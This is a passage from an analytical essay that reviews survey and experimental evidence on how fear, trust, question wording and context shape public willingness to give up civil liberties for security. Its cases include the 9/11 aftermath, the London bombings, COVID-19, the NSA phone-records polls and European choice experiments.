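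Davis also examined what drove the real changes. In the first wave, 85% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, as were 80% of the remaining panel in 2004, but the correlation between this concern and support for civil liberties weakened from −0.24 to −0.13. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted the government most or all of the time rose from 30% in March 2001 to 65% just after the attacks, then fell to 49% by December. Between the second and third waves, people whose trust fell became more protective of civil liberties, while changes in fear had no statistically clear effect. Davis inferred that trust mattered more than fear in the long run. He may be right, but his estimate for fear came from only 275 people and was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

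More than half the original sample had dropped out by 2003. Davis added new respondents that year, and their answers were within four points of the returning panel's on all nine questions. This suggests that dropout did not distort the averages much, but it is weaker evidence about whether the people who left had more changeable views.

### The London bombings of July 2005

The first American interviews began two months after the attacks, too late to show how people responded at once. In Britain, researchers could look at the first few days because the British Social Attitudes Survey was already under way when four bombers killed 52 people on London's public transport on 7 July 2005. Its interviewers visited randomly chosen households from the end of May until November, and that year's questionnaire happened to include questions on anti-terrorist measures.

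In *Wait and see?*, Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021) compared people interviewed before the attack with those interviewed afterwards. Nobody could have planned interview dates around the bombing, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The researchers combined the answers into two indices. One covered privacy and expression, with questions on tapping phones and emails, compulsory identity cards, and bans on protest and free speech. The other covered the legal rights of suspects, including protection from torture and from detention without charge.

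In the first week after the bombing, support for restrictions showed no statistically significant rise on either index. From the second week to the end of the first month, support was higher by about 40% of a standard deviation, enough to move the average person from mild opposition to mild support. The increase on the privacy index then held steady until the survey ended in November, while the increase on the legal-rights index declined slightly.

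During that first week, people were already much more likely to expect another attack and to name terrorism as a concern, so they were not simply numb. They were also more inclined to see human rights law as an obstacle to military operations. Epifanio and colleagues therefore argue that people wait and see, then take their cue from others, rather than demanding harsh measures at once out of fear.

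The finding of no change in the first week is less certain than the later rise because it is based on only about 240 interviews. The privacy index rose by an estimated 0.24 that week, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.59. The estimate for the following weeks was 0.59, at the top of that interval. Answers to all eight individual questions also moved towards restriction in the first week, though most of the changes were small. Epifanio and colleagues report that the later effect was significantly larger than the first-week effect, so some delay is likely. But the data fit a small immediate rise followed by a larger one at least as well as no immediate rise. The abstract of the published version, *Wait and See?* (2023), is more cautious than the working paper and describes "little change" in the first week.

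Epifanio and colleagues first considered whether politicians had caused the second-week rise in support for restrictions. Prime Minister Tony Blair announced twelve measures on 5 August, but support did not increase after his speech. It had also not increased among people who voted for his Labour Party, whom he might have been expected to persuade most easily. The whole rise came from supporters of other parties and, on the privacy index, from people without a degree.

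They found that newspapers in the first week mostly described the attack itself, using words such as "train", "bus" and "tube". Articles on terror laws and counter-terrorism became more common later, at about the time opinion moved. In a blog post about the study, Epifanio and colleagues suggest that the media may have helped persuade people. They could not test this directly, because only thirteen people interviewed in the first week read *The Sun* and only three read *The Guardian*.

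The public also learned within days that the bombers were British citizens, and on 21 July four more men tried and failed to set off bombs in London. Support was no higher in the week after the failed attack than in the week before it, so that event alone probably does not explain the rise. Someone who supported more surveillance after learning that the threat came from within Britain would be responding to a relevant fact, while someone who did so because newspapers kept mentioning terror laws might not be. A cross-sectional survey does not show which of these reasons people had, or how many people moved in the opposite direction.

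Carlos Bozzoli and Cathérine Müller had already used the same survey in a 2011 paper. According to Epifanio and colleagues, they asked how perceived risk affects the demand for security. This is hard to answer from an ordinary survey because people who like strong policing may also report more fear. Bozzoli and Müller used the bombing as an instrument, meaning an outside event that changes perceived risk and affects support for security measures only through that change. The difference in support before and after the attack, divided by the difference in perceived risk, gives the effect of risk on support.

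The weekly pattern casts some doubt on that assumption. Perceived risk jumped in the first week, but most of the rise in support for restrictions came later. If the bombing had raised support only through perceived risk, the two should have risen together, so something else probably contributed.

### How long fear lasts

Both London studies followed people for several months, but Vincenzo Bove and co-authors note in *Are the effects of terrorism short lived* (2023) that the samples were relatively small. Bove's team used a larger survey, conducted monthly over the internet with about 1,300 British voters from 2004 to 2014, to study reactions to the London bombings, the attack on Glasgow airport in June 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013.

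Before these attacks, about 52% of people thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse. The figure rose to more than 75% in the days afterwards and was still above its old level four months later. Anger, disgust, unease and fear followed a similar course. These are averages, and the responses differed greatly between attacks. After the London bombings, perceived risk and negative feelings stayed at about their first-week level for all four months. After the two smaller attacks, they rose just as sharply at first, then fell within weeks and ended at or near their starting point.

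The same researchers studied three foiled plots against aircraft. In the first week, the plots raised perceived risk by about 40% less than the deadly attacks did. In the rest of the first month, the effect was about a quarter as large, and then it disappeared.

This survey did not measure support for restrictions, so it cannot show that support for civil liberties recovers when fear subsides. It does suggest that the plateau in the British Social Attitudes data should not be taken as typical, because the London bombings had unusually lasting effects. In the American panel, fear stayed high but became less closely linked to people's views on civil liberties, which is another reason for caution.

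### The pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study a danger that rose and fell at different times in different places. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. A more detailed survey in March and April 2020 reached 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

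In their main question, Alsan and colleagues asked how far people agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis for the health and well-being of society. They counted anyone who answered above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, the share who were willing ranged from 42% in Japan to 83% in China, with about 61% in the United States. In most countries, this share fell until mid-June as infections and worry declined.

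The weekly survey measured worry by asking people how concerned they were about their own health, the health of elderly people nearby and the ability of hospitals to cope. People who worried more were more willing to give up rights. For each standard deviation of extra worry, the share willing to do so was 11 percentage points higher on average. The difference ranged from 4 points in Singapore to 15 in the United States.

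Alsan and colleagues then tried to establish whether worry was the cause. Their first method used weekly changes in local deaths as an instrument, much as Bozzoli and Müller had used the bombing. They compared each region with itself over time and allowed for worldwide trends, earlier deaths, lockdowns and people's opinion of the government's response. When local deaths were one standard deviation higher, worry was 0.073 standard deviations higher and the willing share was 0.8 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.8 by 0.073 gives an effect of about 11 points for a full standard deviation of worry. (The exact estimate, without rounding, was 10.5.)

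About 83,000 people took the weekly survey more than once, so the researchers could also compare each person's answers across weeks. This gave a similar estimate, so different kinds of people answering in different weeks cannot fully explain the overall result. The London studies could not make this comparison.

The second method was an experiment within the detailed survey. In every country except China, a random half of the respondents saw screens that explained how fast the virus could spread, how it could overwhelm hospitals and how public health measures could slow it. The table compares the two methods. Each figure is the estimated increase in the willing share, in percentage points, when worry rises by one standard deviation.

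| What people would accept | From local deaths | From the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing their own rights | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Relaxing privacy protections | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Government control of the media | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Suspending democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 |

Worry increases willingness to give up civil liberties under both methods, and because the methods have different weaknesses, this general result is fairly strong. The results differ on which liberties are most vulnerable. Suspending democratic procedures shows the largest effect in one column and the smallest in the other. Worry had no detectable effect on an index of restrictions on movement, which included closing borders and arresting people who left home without permission.

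In the experiment, an increase in worry of one standard deviation raised willingness to give up civil liberties by 68% to 83% of the gap between China and the United States. The effect was 0.348 compared with a gap of 0.512 (68%) on an index of general willingness to sacrifice rights, and 0.647 compared with a gap of 0.778 (83%) on an index of privacy questions.

The comparison describes a change in worry about eight times as large as the one the experiment produced. The information screens raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations, and raised the share of people willing to sacrifice their own rights by about two points. The estimates are also imprecise. If we take the gap as known, the 95% confidence interval for general rights runs from about 5% to about 130% of it.

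The screens may have changed people's beliefs about whether restrictions work, as well as how worried they were. They explained that restrictions could keep hospitals from filling up, and some people may have accepted the restrictions for that reason. Krueger and colleagues found that beliefs of this kind mattered a great deal for counterterrorism. Alsan and colleagues found that worries about the economy or later misuse of data could not explain their results, but these checks do not cover beliefs about effectiveness. Either way, people would be responding to something relevant.

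### Changed circumstances or changed values

In a simple model by Alsan and colleagues, person *i* gives up liberty *j* when the health risk they perceive, *R*ᵢ, is greater than a threshold, *c*ᵢⱼ. A person can come to accept a restriction because they perceive more risk, with no change in values, or because their threshold has fallen, which means they care less about the liberty. The researchers say they did not try to separate these explanations, so their results do not show whether people's values changed.

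The detailed survey came closer to measuring the threshold by asking people to imagine 100 compatriots who would otherwise die of COVID-19 and give the smallest number a policy would have to save before they would support it. Among people who did not see the screens, the average was 49 lives for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone. One standard deviation of extra worry lowered these figures by about 11 and 14 lives, respectively.

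People may not mean such numbers literally. On average, they required 43 lives before they would support a recommendation to stay at home, and 52 before they would support arresting people who went out without permission. A gap of nine lives seems very small for such different policies. Some respondents may have chosen a figure near the middle of the scale because they had no threshold in mind. The question also left people to guess how many would die without the policy. When a separate survey gave that number, answers to the two versions had an average correlation of 0.76.

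### Who was less willing

Poorer and less educated people were less willing to give up their rights. In the detailed survey, the share willing to do so was 14 percentage points lower in the bottom quarter of incomes than in the top quarter, and 7 points lower among people without a college degree than among graduates. It was also 8 points lower among Black Americans than among white Americans, even though COVID-19 hit communities of colour especially hard. Davis and Silver had found a similar racial difference in a different kind of emergency nearly two decades earlier.

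Alsan and colleagues suggest that people with little money or influence depend more on formal rights because they cannot lobby or donate to protect their interests. They also point to black Americans' long struggle for equal rights. Experience of repressive government may have a similar effect. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing to sacrifice rights than other South Koreans. Supporters of the party in power were 4 points more willing to do so than other people, consistent with the American findings on trust.

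These patterns are relevant to Waldron's worry about who loses liberty and who gains security, because a national majority for a restriction may depend on people who have less reason to fear its misuse.

### Do the answers match what people do?

In the detailed survey, Alsan and colleagues described a contact-tracing app from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked whether people wanted a link to find out more. About 47% of those who had not seen the information screens said yes. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised that share by 22 percentage points, so worry affected more than people's agreement with general statements. But asking for a link takes much less commitment than installing an app and leaving it on.

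The researchers also ran a separate survey in which choices had consequences. They told participants that one randomly chosen person among them would decide whether $1,000 of research money went to a group that defends civil liberties, such as Privacy International or Reporters Without Borders, or stayed with the research team. Participants could also ask the team to advertise real petitions against compulsory vaccination, curfews and lockdowns to ten people on social media. These choices correlated strongly with answers to the main survey questions.

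That is good evidence that the answers were not just random or polite. It is weaker evidence of how much liberty people would give up, because the donation came from someone else's money and the petition required no sacrifice from the participant. Neither choice required anyone to hand over their own data or stay at home.

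## Experiments that change the wording or the facts of the question

Between 6 and 11 June 2013, three American polls asked about the NSA's telephone-records programme, which *The Guardian* had just revealed. All three mentioned the fight against terrorism, but their results ranged from a 15-point margin in favour of the programme to a 20-point margin against. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares the questions and the ones asked just before them.

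| Poll | What people heard about the programme | What they had already answered | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center and *The Washington Post* | The NSA gets secret court orders to track the call records of millions of Americans | Whether investigating terrorist threats matters more than avoiding intrusions on privacy | 56% | 41% |
| CBS News | Federal agencies collect the phone records of ordinary Americans | How concerned they were about losing privacy | 38% | 58% |
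| Gallup | A federal agency obtained company records to compile logs of calls and internet communications | How closely they were following the news about it | 37% | 53% |

Support differed by 19 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce in samples of about 1,000. Comparing margins exaggerates the disagreement, because each person who switches sides takes one from one side and adds one to the other, changing the margin by two people.

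iMediaEthics mostly blames the earlier questions. In the Pew poll, 62% had just said that investigating threats was more important than avoiding intrusions on privacy, and they may then have felt bound to accept a programme that investigated threats. CBS had reminded people of their privacy instead. Neither reminder contained any news about the programme, so any effect it had would be a sign of instability, as with the Cold War question about communist reporters. Gallup's interviewers gave no such reminder and got nearly the same result as CBS, which iMediaEthics takes as evidence that Pew's first question raised support. However, Gallup also left out the court orders, added internet records and asked whether people approved of the programme rather than whether they found it acceptable. Any of these differences could have mattered.

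Polls from 2006 suggest that the last difference mattered. In May that year, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a database of telephone records. ABC News' *Phone-Records Surveillance Is Broadly Acceptable to Public* (2006) describes a poll with *The Washington Post* in which 63% called this an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. In Gallup's *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006), only 43% approved. That 20-point gap is almost the same as the one between Pew and Gallup in 2013, although the ABC question did not mention a court. ABC told people that the NSA was not listening to the calls, which might have reassured them, but *Newsweek* told its respondents the same thing. When *Newsweek* asked whether the programme was a necessary tool or went too far, only 41% called it a necessary tool.

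People can accept something they do not approve of without contradicting themselves, as Gallup's Frank Newport points out in *Examining Americans' Attitudes About the NSA Surveillance Program*. In Gallup's 2013 poll, 21% disapproved of the programme but said there could be circumstances in which such a database would be right. Adding them to the 37% who approved gives 58%, close to Pew's 56%. The match may be a coincidence, since someone can imagine such circumstances without accepting the programme as it stands. The CBS poll, reported by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues in *Most disapprove of gov't phone snooping of ordinary Americans*, is better evidence. In that poll, 53% called the collection a necessary tool for finding terrorists, but only 38% approved of collecting ordinary people's records. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% thought the collection necessary but did not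 approve of it.

Many people also had no firm opinion. About a third of Pew's sample were not following the story at all, yet only about 3% gave no answer. In an online HuffPost/YouGov poll (HuffPost, 2013), 55% considered the programme an unnecessary intrusion, 22% considered it justified, and the remaining 23% took neither side. People with strong views were more evenly divided, with 30% of Pew's respondents feeling strongly that the programme was acceptable and 27% feeling strongly that it was not.

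### Whether Republicans and Democrats changed places

Republicans supported NSA surveillance more than Democrats did under President George W. Bush, and less under President Barack Obama. The best-known comparison, in Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), is between Pew's June 2013 poll and an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll from January 2006. The table adds three polls with more similar questions.

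| What people judged | Date | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to suspects' calls without court approval (ABC and *Post*) | January 2006 | 75% | 36% |
| Collecting phone records (ABC and *Post*) | May 2006 | 85% | 45% |
| Collecting phone records under secret court orders (Pew and *Post*) | June 2013 | 52% | 64% |
| Collecting phone records (Gallup) | May 2006 | 72% | 20% |
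| Collecting phone and internet records (Gallup) | June 2013 | 32% | 49% |

The questions from January 2006 and June 2013 describe different programmes. As the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out at the time, the 2006 question concerned surveillance without a court's approval, while the 2013 question mentioned court orders. The surveillance described in 2006 involved listening to the calls and reading the emails of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. The programme described in 2013 covered millions of Americans but involved only their call records.

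The same person could therefore have answered the two questions differently without changing their views. A Democrat who cared most about judicial approval could reject the first programme and accept the second, while a Republican who thought the government should watch only suspects could do the opposite. Many people do care who is being watched, since 75% of the CBS sample in 2013 approved of collecting suspects' phone records, about twice as many as approved of collecting ordinary Americans' records. The overall rise in acceptance from 51% to 56% is no stronger evidence that people changed their minds, because Gallup's *Where Do Americans Stand on the Wiretapping Issue?* lists a second ABC and *Post* poll, from late January 2006, that used the same wording and already found 56%.

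Gallup's own two polls match each other much better. Neither question mentioned a court, and both concerned company records rather than the content of calls. Support still fell by 40 points among Republicans and rose by 29 among Democrats. The 2013 question added internet records, which might have reduced support, but it is hard to see why that would happen only among Republicans. In 2006, 54% of Gallup's sample thought the programme definitely or probably broke the law. News of court orders might have reassured some of them by 2013, but that should have raised support in both parties.

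Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) attributes the reversal to the change of president, the most plausible explanation. Switching could be reasonable, since someone who distrusted Bush and trusted Obama could expect less abuse under Obama. Trust in government also mattered in the American panel after 11 September. But the programme lasted from one presidency into the next, so anyone who accepted it because of the current president was ignoring who might control it later. Some of the shift may also have come from people who stopped calling themselves Republicans or Democrats in the meantime.

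### Pew's experiment with four elements

To find out what a particular phrase does, pollsters can randomly assign people to hear a question with or without it. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment of this kind, with telephone interviews of 2,002 adults between 11 and 21 July 2013. Interviewers asked each person whether they would favour or oppose a government programme covering nearly all calls or emails in the United States. According to the questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), they varied four elements:

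- whether the programme covered phone calls or emails;
- whether it collected data such as dates, times and phone numbers or email addresses, or the recordings and text themselves;
- whether the question included the words "with court approval";
- whether it included the words "as part of anti-terrorism efforts".

The experiment used sixteen versions of the question. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 percentage points, and mentioning anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. Each comparison had about 1,000 people on each side, so chance could account for roughly four points either way, ignoring the effects of weighting. Support was also higher for collecting data about communications than for collecting their content. It was 31% whether the question mentioned calls or emails, according to Slate's *How to Get More People to Approve of the NSA's Data Snooping* (2013).

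Pew combined the versions about calls with those about emails, which left eight versions with about 250 people each. The most popular version, which 41% supported, described collecting only data about communications, with court approval and as part of anti-terrorism efforts. The least popular, which 16% supported, described collecting the content of communications and didn't mention courts or terrorism. If the separate effects add up, the difference between data and content accounts for only about 4 of the 25 points between these two versions. Every version had more opponents than supporters. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to the changes, as did people of different ages.

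Most of the changes altered the facts as well as the wording, so these results don't measure how easily words sway people. Court approval is the clearest case. It is a safeguard that a careful person should give some weight, so the 12 points are not in themselves evidence of instability. In a separate Pew survey, support for the real programme was more closely linked to people's impressions of court oversight than to their other perceptions of the programme.

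People who had assumed that no judge was involved learned something important from the phrase. People who knew about the court but did not think of it until the interviewer mentioned it gave answers that depended on what happened to come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman describe. The experiment cannot separate the two groups. The phrase may also have reassured people too much. Slate calls it "a little misleading" because the court that oversees the NSA works in secret and hears only the government's side. Some of those who approved might have had good reason to change their minds again if they had learned this.

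The mention of terrorism is harder to classify as a change in wording or in facts. By July 2013, people who had followed the news knew that the government defended the programme as a way to catch terrorists, so the phrase only reminded them of this. But others might have wondered whether the government would use the records against ordinary criminals or political opponents, and the phrase suggested a limit on that use.

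An earlier experiment by CBS News and *The New York Times*, which Gallup described in its 2006 article on wiretapping, came closer to changing only the description. All respondents heard that Bush had authorised wiretaps without warrants after 11 September 2001. One version added that he said this was necessary to reduce the threat of terrorism, and 53% of those who heard it approved of the wiretaps, compared with 46% of those who heard the other version. The extra words added little information, because the reference to 11 September had already made the purpose fairly obvious. The justification was not the only difference, though, because the version that included it called him "President Bush" and the other called him "George W. Bush".

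By contrast, recording nearly everyone's calls is a much greater intrusion than listing the numbers they dial, but in Pew's experiment it seems to have lowered support for the programme by only a few points. Some people may have opposed both so firmly that the difference did not matter to them. Others may have assumed that a government that collects the numbers will also listen to the calls. If neither explanation is right, people gave a relevant fact less weight than it deserved, a failing that a test of consistency across wordings would not detect.

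Whether a programme already exists may matter more than any of the phrases tested in Pew's experiment. In another Pew survey that July, 50% approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts and 44% disapproved. Approval was nine points higher than support for the most popular version in the experiment, even though the survey question did not mention a court. Pew suggests that the tense was responsible, since the survey asked whether people approved of something the government was doing, while the experiment asked whether they would favour something it might do. An existing programme may deserve some benefit of the doubt, because officials have had a chance to see whether it works. People may also get used to whatever is in place. However, Pew did not assign the tense at random, so other differences between the surveys could have contributed.

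### Changing the danger

Other researchers have kept the question the same and changed the situation that people imagine. In *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism*, Garcia and Geva (2016) varied how serious a terrorist attack was, how intrusive the government's response was, and whether the terrorism was domestic or transnational. Each factor had two possible values, and each participant read one of the eight resulting versions.

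Lecture slides by the political scientist Rotem Dvir, *Psychological and Social effects of Terrorism Vol. 2* (2020), reproduce some of the text. In the high-threat version, attacks killed 86 federal employees and 140 civilians, the terrorists threatened worse attacks, and the government raised its alert to the highest level. In the low-threat version, two federal agents were injured, and officials expected no similar attack. The more intrusive law let the government store everyone's financial, educational and travel information, take random DNA samples at airport checkpoints and restrict protections against arbitrary arrest. The milder law tightened immigration rules and let police use cameras that read number plates.

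In Garcia and Geva's experiment, a greater threat made people more willing to give up civil liberties only if they thought the measures would be effective, and only if the terrorism was transnational. Krueger and colleagues' telephone survey similarly found that fear mattered mainly among people who expected surveillance to work. Randomisation makes the experiment's evidence about threat stronger, because people who already liked surveillance could not choose to read about the deadlier attack. It does not strengthen the evidence about effectiveness, which was not one of the three things the experiment varied.

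Garcia and Geva conclude that the public will refuse to give up liberties in response to domestic terrorism, however severe the threat or effective the policy. This may be too strong, because both laws included restrictions on immigration, which would do little to stop an attack by citizens. Someone could reasonably have supported these laws only against foreign terrorists. A law aimed at domestic groups might have received more support.

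In other cases, a suspect's identity seems to affect people's answers when it should not. In a 2011 experiment summarised by Dvir, Piazza described terrorism suspects to about 1,200 people, using names or group membership to identify the suspects as Muslim or non-Muslim. Participants supported detaining Islamist suspects but not right-wing ones. A suspect's religion or politics alone is not a good reason for detention, so this looks more like prejudice than context dependence, although some participants may have believed that one kind of suspect was more dangerous.

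### Who proposes the measure and whom it covers

A German experiment from June 2022 found no such difference between attackers. *Security vs. civil liberties* (2023) describes how 2,045 people each imagined a terrorist attack that injured several people, followed by a proposal to monitor phone calls, letters, emails, social media and chats. They rated their support for the proposal from 1 to 10. The text varied four things at random, and some versions left each of them unspecified:

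- whether the attackers were Islamist, right-wing or climate radicals;
- whether there was a serious danger to the respondent, family and friends;
- whether politicians from the Greens or from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) made the proposal;
- whether the surveillance covered every citizen or only suspects.

The attackers' motives had no detectable effect on support for surveillance. Even AfD supporters who read about right-wing terrorists, and Green supporters who read about climate radicals, were about as willing to accept it as when the attackers had other motives. The same was true of people with extreme views or a tendency towards violence, but those groups were very small. Piazza's respondents judged the detention of particular suspects, while the Germans judged surveillance that might cover themselves. People may discriminate more readily when a measure would restrict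 somebody else, which is the danger Waldron saw in exchanging one group's liberty for another's security.

Support did depend on whom the surveillance covered. Compared with a proposal that did not specify this, support was 0.66 points higher if the surveillance was limited to suspects and 0.57 points lower if it covered everyone. This 1.23-point difference is in the same direction as the CBS result about suspects and ordinary Americans. People may have been protecting their own privacy, or they may have thought it wrong to watch anyone without grounds for suspicion. The experiment cannot show which motive applied, because surveillance of every citizen always included the respondent.

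The effect of party depended on whether people disliked the party making the proposal. Support fell by an average of 0.49 points when the Greens made the proposal and 0.91 when the AfD did. People who disliked the AfD rated its proposal about two points lower than other people did, and people who disliked the Greens rated theirs about 1.3 points lower. But supporters of each party rated its proposal no higher than neutral people did. The Americans who changed their answers between Bush and Obama seem to have responded to both a president they liked and one they disliked, whereas the German results show a response only to disliked parties.

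People may object more to surveillance proposed by a party they dislike because they expect that party to abuse it, even though the surveillance itself is no more intrusive. If so, their judgement is context-dependent. Researchers could test this by telling people that an independent body would run the surveillance whichever party proposed it. If the party then made no difference, people had probably been worried about who would hold the power; otherwise, they were probably just reacting to the party's name.

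Reading that they and their families were in danger had no overall effect on people's support for surveillance, which seems to contradict the evidence from London and the pandemic. But the experiment hardly tested the effect of feeling threatened, because everyone had imagined an attack, and people who read that they were in danger did not report feeling more personally threatened than the others. These people supported surveillance of suspects more than surveillance of everyone, while those who read that they were not in danger showed no significant difference. The paper suggests that threatened people may not want the added burden of being watched. That is possible, but if the text did not make them feel threatened, it is unclear why it would have this effect, so the result may be due to chance.

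### Showing people both versions

None of these experiments separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts. To do so, researchers could tell one group that a search power stops six planned attacks out of ten, and another that it fails to stop four out of ten. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be a framing effect. Researchers could then show both descriptions to the same people and see whether they still gave different answers.

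*Fallible but improvable* reports an experiment of this second kind on general moral judgements rather than surveillance. The 1,313 participants judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but participants rated them differently 62% of the time. Many of these differences were small, since the average gap across all pairs was about one step on the scale.

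Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them separately, as before. Another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their original answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

| How people saw the cases the second time | Average reduction in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
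| On separate screens | 23% | 38% |
| Together | 38% | 52% |
| Together, after checking their first answers | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together therefore reduced inconsistency by 15 percentage points more than seeing them separately, a statistically significant difference. Checking the first answers reduced it by a further 10 points, but this could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Even people who saw the cases separately became more consistent, perhaps because they had already seen all the cases and begun to compare them.

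The gains may partly reflect a wish to look consistent to the researchers. People who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to correct it, but some corrected their answers without recognising any inconsistency, and others recognised it and left their answers unchanged. If similar results held for surveillance, a poll that asks each person only one version of a question would overstate how much wording affects people's considered views.

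Showing people two versions of a question side by side could also help to separate framing effects from responses to relevant facts. People who value court approval should still prefer the version of Pew's programme that has it when they see both versions. The CBS poll came close to this comparison by asking about both suspects and ordinary Americans, and the two results were still 37 points apart. When two descriptions give identical facts, people should bring their answers together once they notice that only the wording differs. In the moral experiment, though, people who saw the cases together left a quarter of their inconsistent pairs unchanged. Some may not have cared about the inconsistency, and others may have seen a difference between the cases that the researchers had missed.

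## Choice experiments that measure how much liberty people give up for safety

In Pew's wording experiment, mentioning court approval raised support for surveillance by 12 percentage points. The experiment did not measure what people would give up for that approval, for example whether they would accept longer storage of their records. Researchers can measure this with a discrete choice experiment, which political scientists call a conjoint experiment. It is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary by design. Most options are better than the alternatives in some ways and worse in others, so people have to decide which features matter more to them.

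### From choices to exchange rates

The researcher first decides which features to vary and which values, called levels, each can take. In *Public preferences for internet surveillance, data retention and privacy enhancing services*, Potoglou, Dunkerley and colleagues (2017) asked Europeans to choose between internet providers that differed in six features, such as how long they stored records and when they let the police watch customers continuously. One feature had five levels and the others had four, which makes 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 possible providers and about 13 million pairs. So the researchers used software to pick a small set of pairs that still let them estimate the effect of every level. Each person saw five pairs and chose one provider or neither from each.

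The researcher then fits a random utility model to the choices. It assumes that option *i* gives a person the utility

*U*ᵢ = *β*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *β*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ᵢₖ + *ε*ᵢ

where each *x* describes a feature of the option, each *β* is the weight people give that feature, and *ε* is an error term. The error covers everything else that affected the choice, including features the researcher left out, unmeasured differences in taste, and carelessness. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. If *V*ᵢ is the weighted sum without the error, and the errors are independent and follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing option *i* is

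*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the options on offer. This is the multinomial logit model, and software can search for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose measures differ only in how many attacks they prevent in a decade, with a weight of 0.6 per attack, and how many months the government stores everyone's call records, with a weight of −0.1 per month. Measure A prevents four attacks and stores records for six months, so *V* = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Measure B prevents one attack and stores records for two months, so *V* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The model predicts that people will choose A in exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(0.4)), or about 80%, of cases. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two weights, ignoring the minus sign. Here it is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so people would accept six more months of storage for each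 additional attack prevented.

Utility has no natural unit, so the model fixes the size of the error and measures the weights relative to it. Suppose another group has the same values but answers less carefully, so its errors are twice as large. It will choose A only 67% of the time, and its estimated weights will be half as big, at 0.3 and −0.05, but their ratio will still be six. A researcher who compared the raw weights might conclude that the second group cared less about both attacks and privacy, when it was only less careful. The ratio stays the same only if the noise affects all features equally, so it will change if tired people stop reading about storage and look only at attacks.

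A single weight per feature also implies that the exchange rate is the same however much privacy people have left, whereas in the logarithmic example at the beginning it changed with the amounts. Researchers can avoid this assumption by estimating a separate weight for each level of a feature, as Potoglou and colleagues did for most features. To find out how much of the error comes from people who would answer differently next week, they would still need to repeat a choice task, as in the studies described in a later section.

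Political scientists often report a simpler quantity, the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance that an option is chosen when one of its features changes. If the features vary independently at random, it can be calculated by subtracting one percentage from another. For instance, if people chose 58% of the measures that required a warrant and 42% of those that did not, the effect of a warrant would be 16 percentage points. That figure is an average over all the respondents and all the other features of the measures. It could therefore be smaller if some measures also allowed torture, because many people would choose based on torture whatever the rules on warrants.

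### Rail travel, internet providers and health records

The largest choice experiment on privacy and security is the survey by PACT, one of the European projects that criticized the trade-off model. *Public Perception of Security and Privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2015) reports that the survey collected over 26,000 responses in 27 EU countries in the autumn of 2013. The choices concerned travelling by train or metro, picking an internet provider, and storing health records. Each person answered five questions in each of two settings. Fieldwork began in August, two months after the first reports about the NSA's collection of telephone records, so Europeans may have been unusually worried about surveillance.

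People wanted some surveillance on railways, but not the maximum. *Public preference for data privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2016) found that respondents generally preferred having some security cameras. Swedes preferred the most advanced type, which could recognise faces. Most people wanted the operator to store the footage instead of only watching it live, although Greeks did not. Respondents preferred storage for 15 days to a shorter period or 45 days. They also preferred unarmed guards to none. Most disliked physical security checks, but respondents in Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom favoured sending randomly selected passengers through a metal detector or body scanner.

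People often pick a middle option because it looks like a sensible compromise, so the preference for 15 days may not reflect a settled view about how long footage is useful. Offering 15, 45 and 90 days could have made 45 days the favourite. Researchers could test this by giving different groups different ranges. If the preferred period moved, that would suggest people were forming the preference as they answered.

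The results also differed by setting. According to *Assessing the Public Perception of Security and Privacy*, a summary by RAND, which led the survey, most people disliked letting police outside their own country see camera footage or internet records. But they preferred health records to be accessible across the EU rather than only at home, though they disliked anyone other than medical practitioners viewing them. A single preference about sending data abroad can't explain both results. They are easy to understand under contextual integrity, because a doctor who treats a patient on holiday uses the records for their original purpose and a foreign police force does not.

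Potoglou and colleagues analysed the internet choices of 16,463 people who had used the internet before. The table gives the average weight of each level in their model, relative to the starting level in the second column, which has a weight of zero.

| Feature | Starting level | Weights of the other levels |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores | Nothing | Websites visited −0.333; websites and location −0.464; websites, location and contacts −0.721; all activity, including the text of emails −0.847 |
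| How long it stores this | 1 month | 6 months −0.122; 1 year −0.222; 5 years −0.466 |
| Who else can get access if a court sees a need | Nobody | Police at home −0.144; police across Europe −0.510; police worldwide −0.644 |
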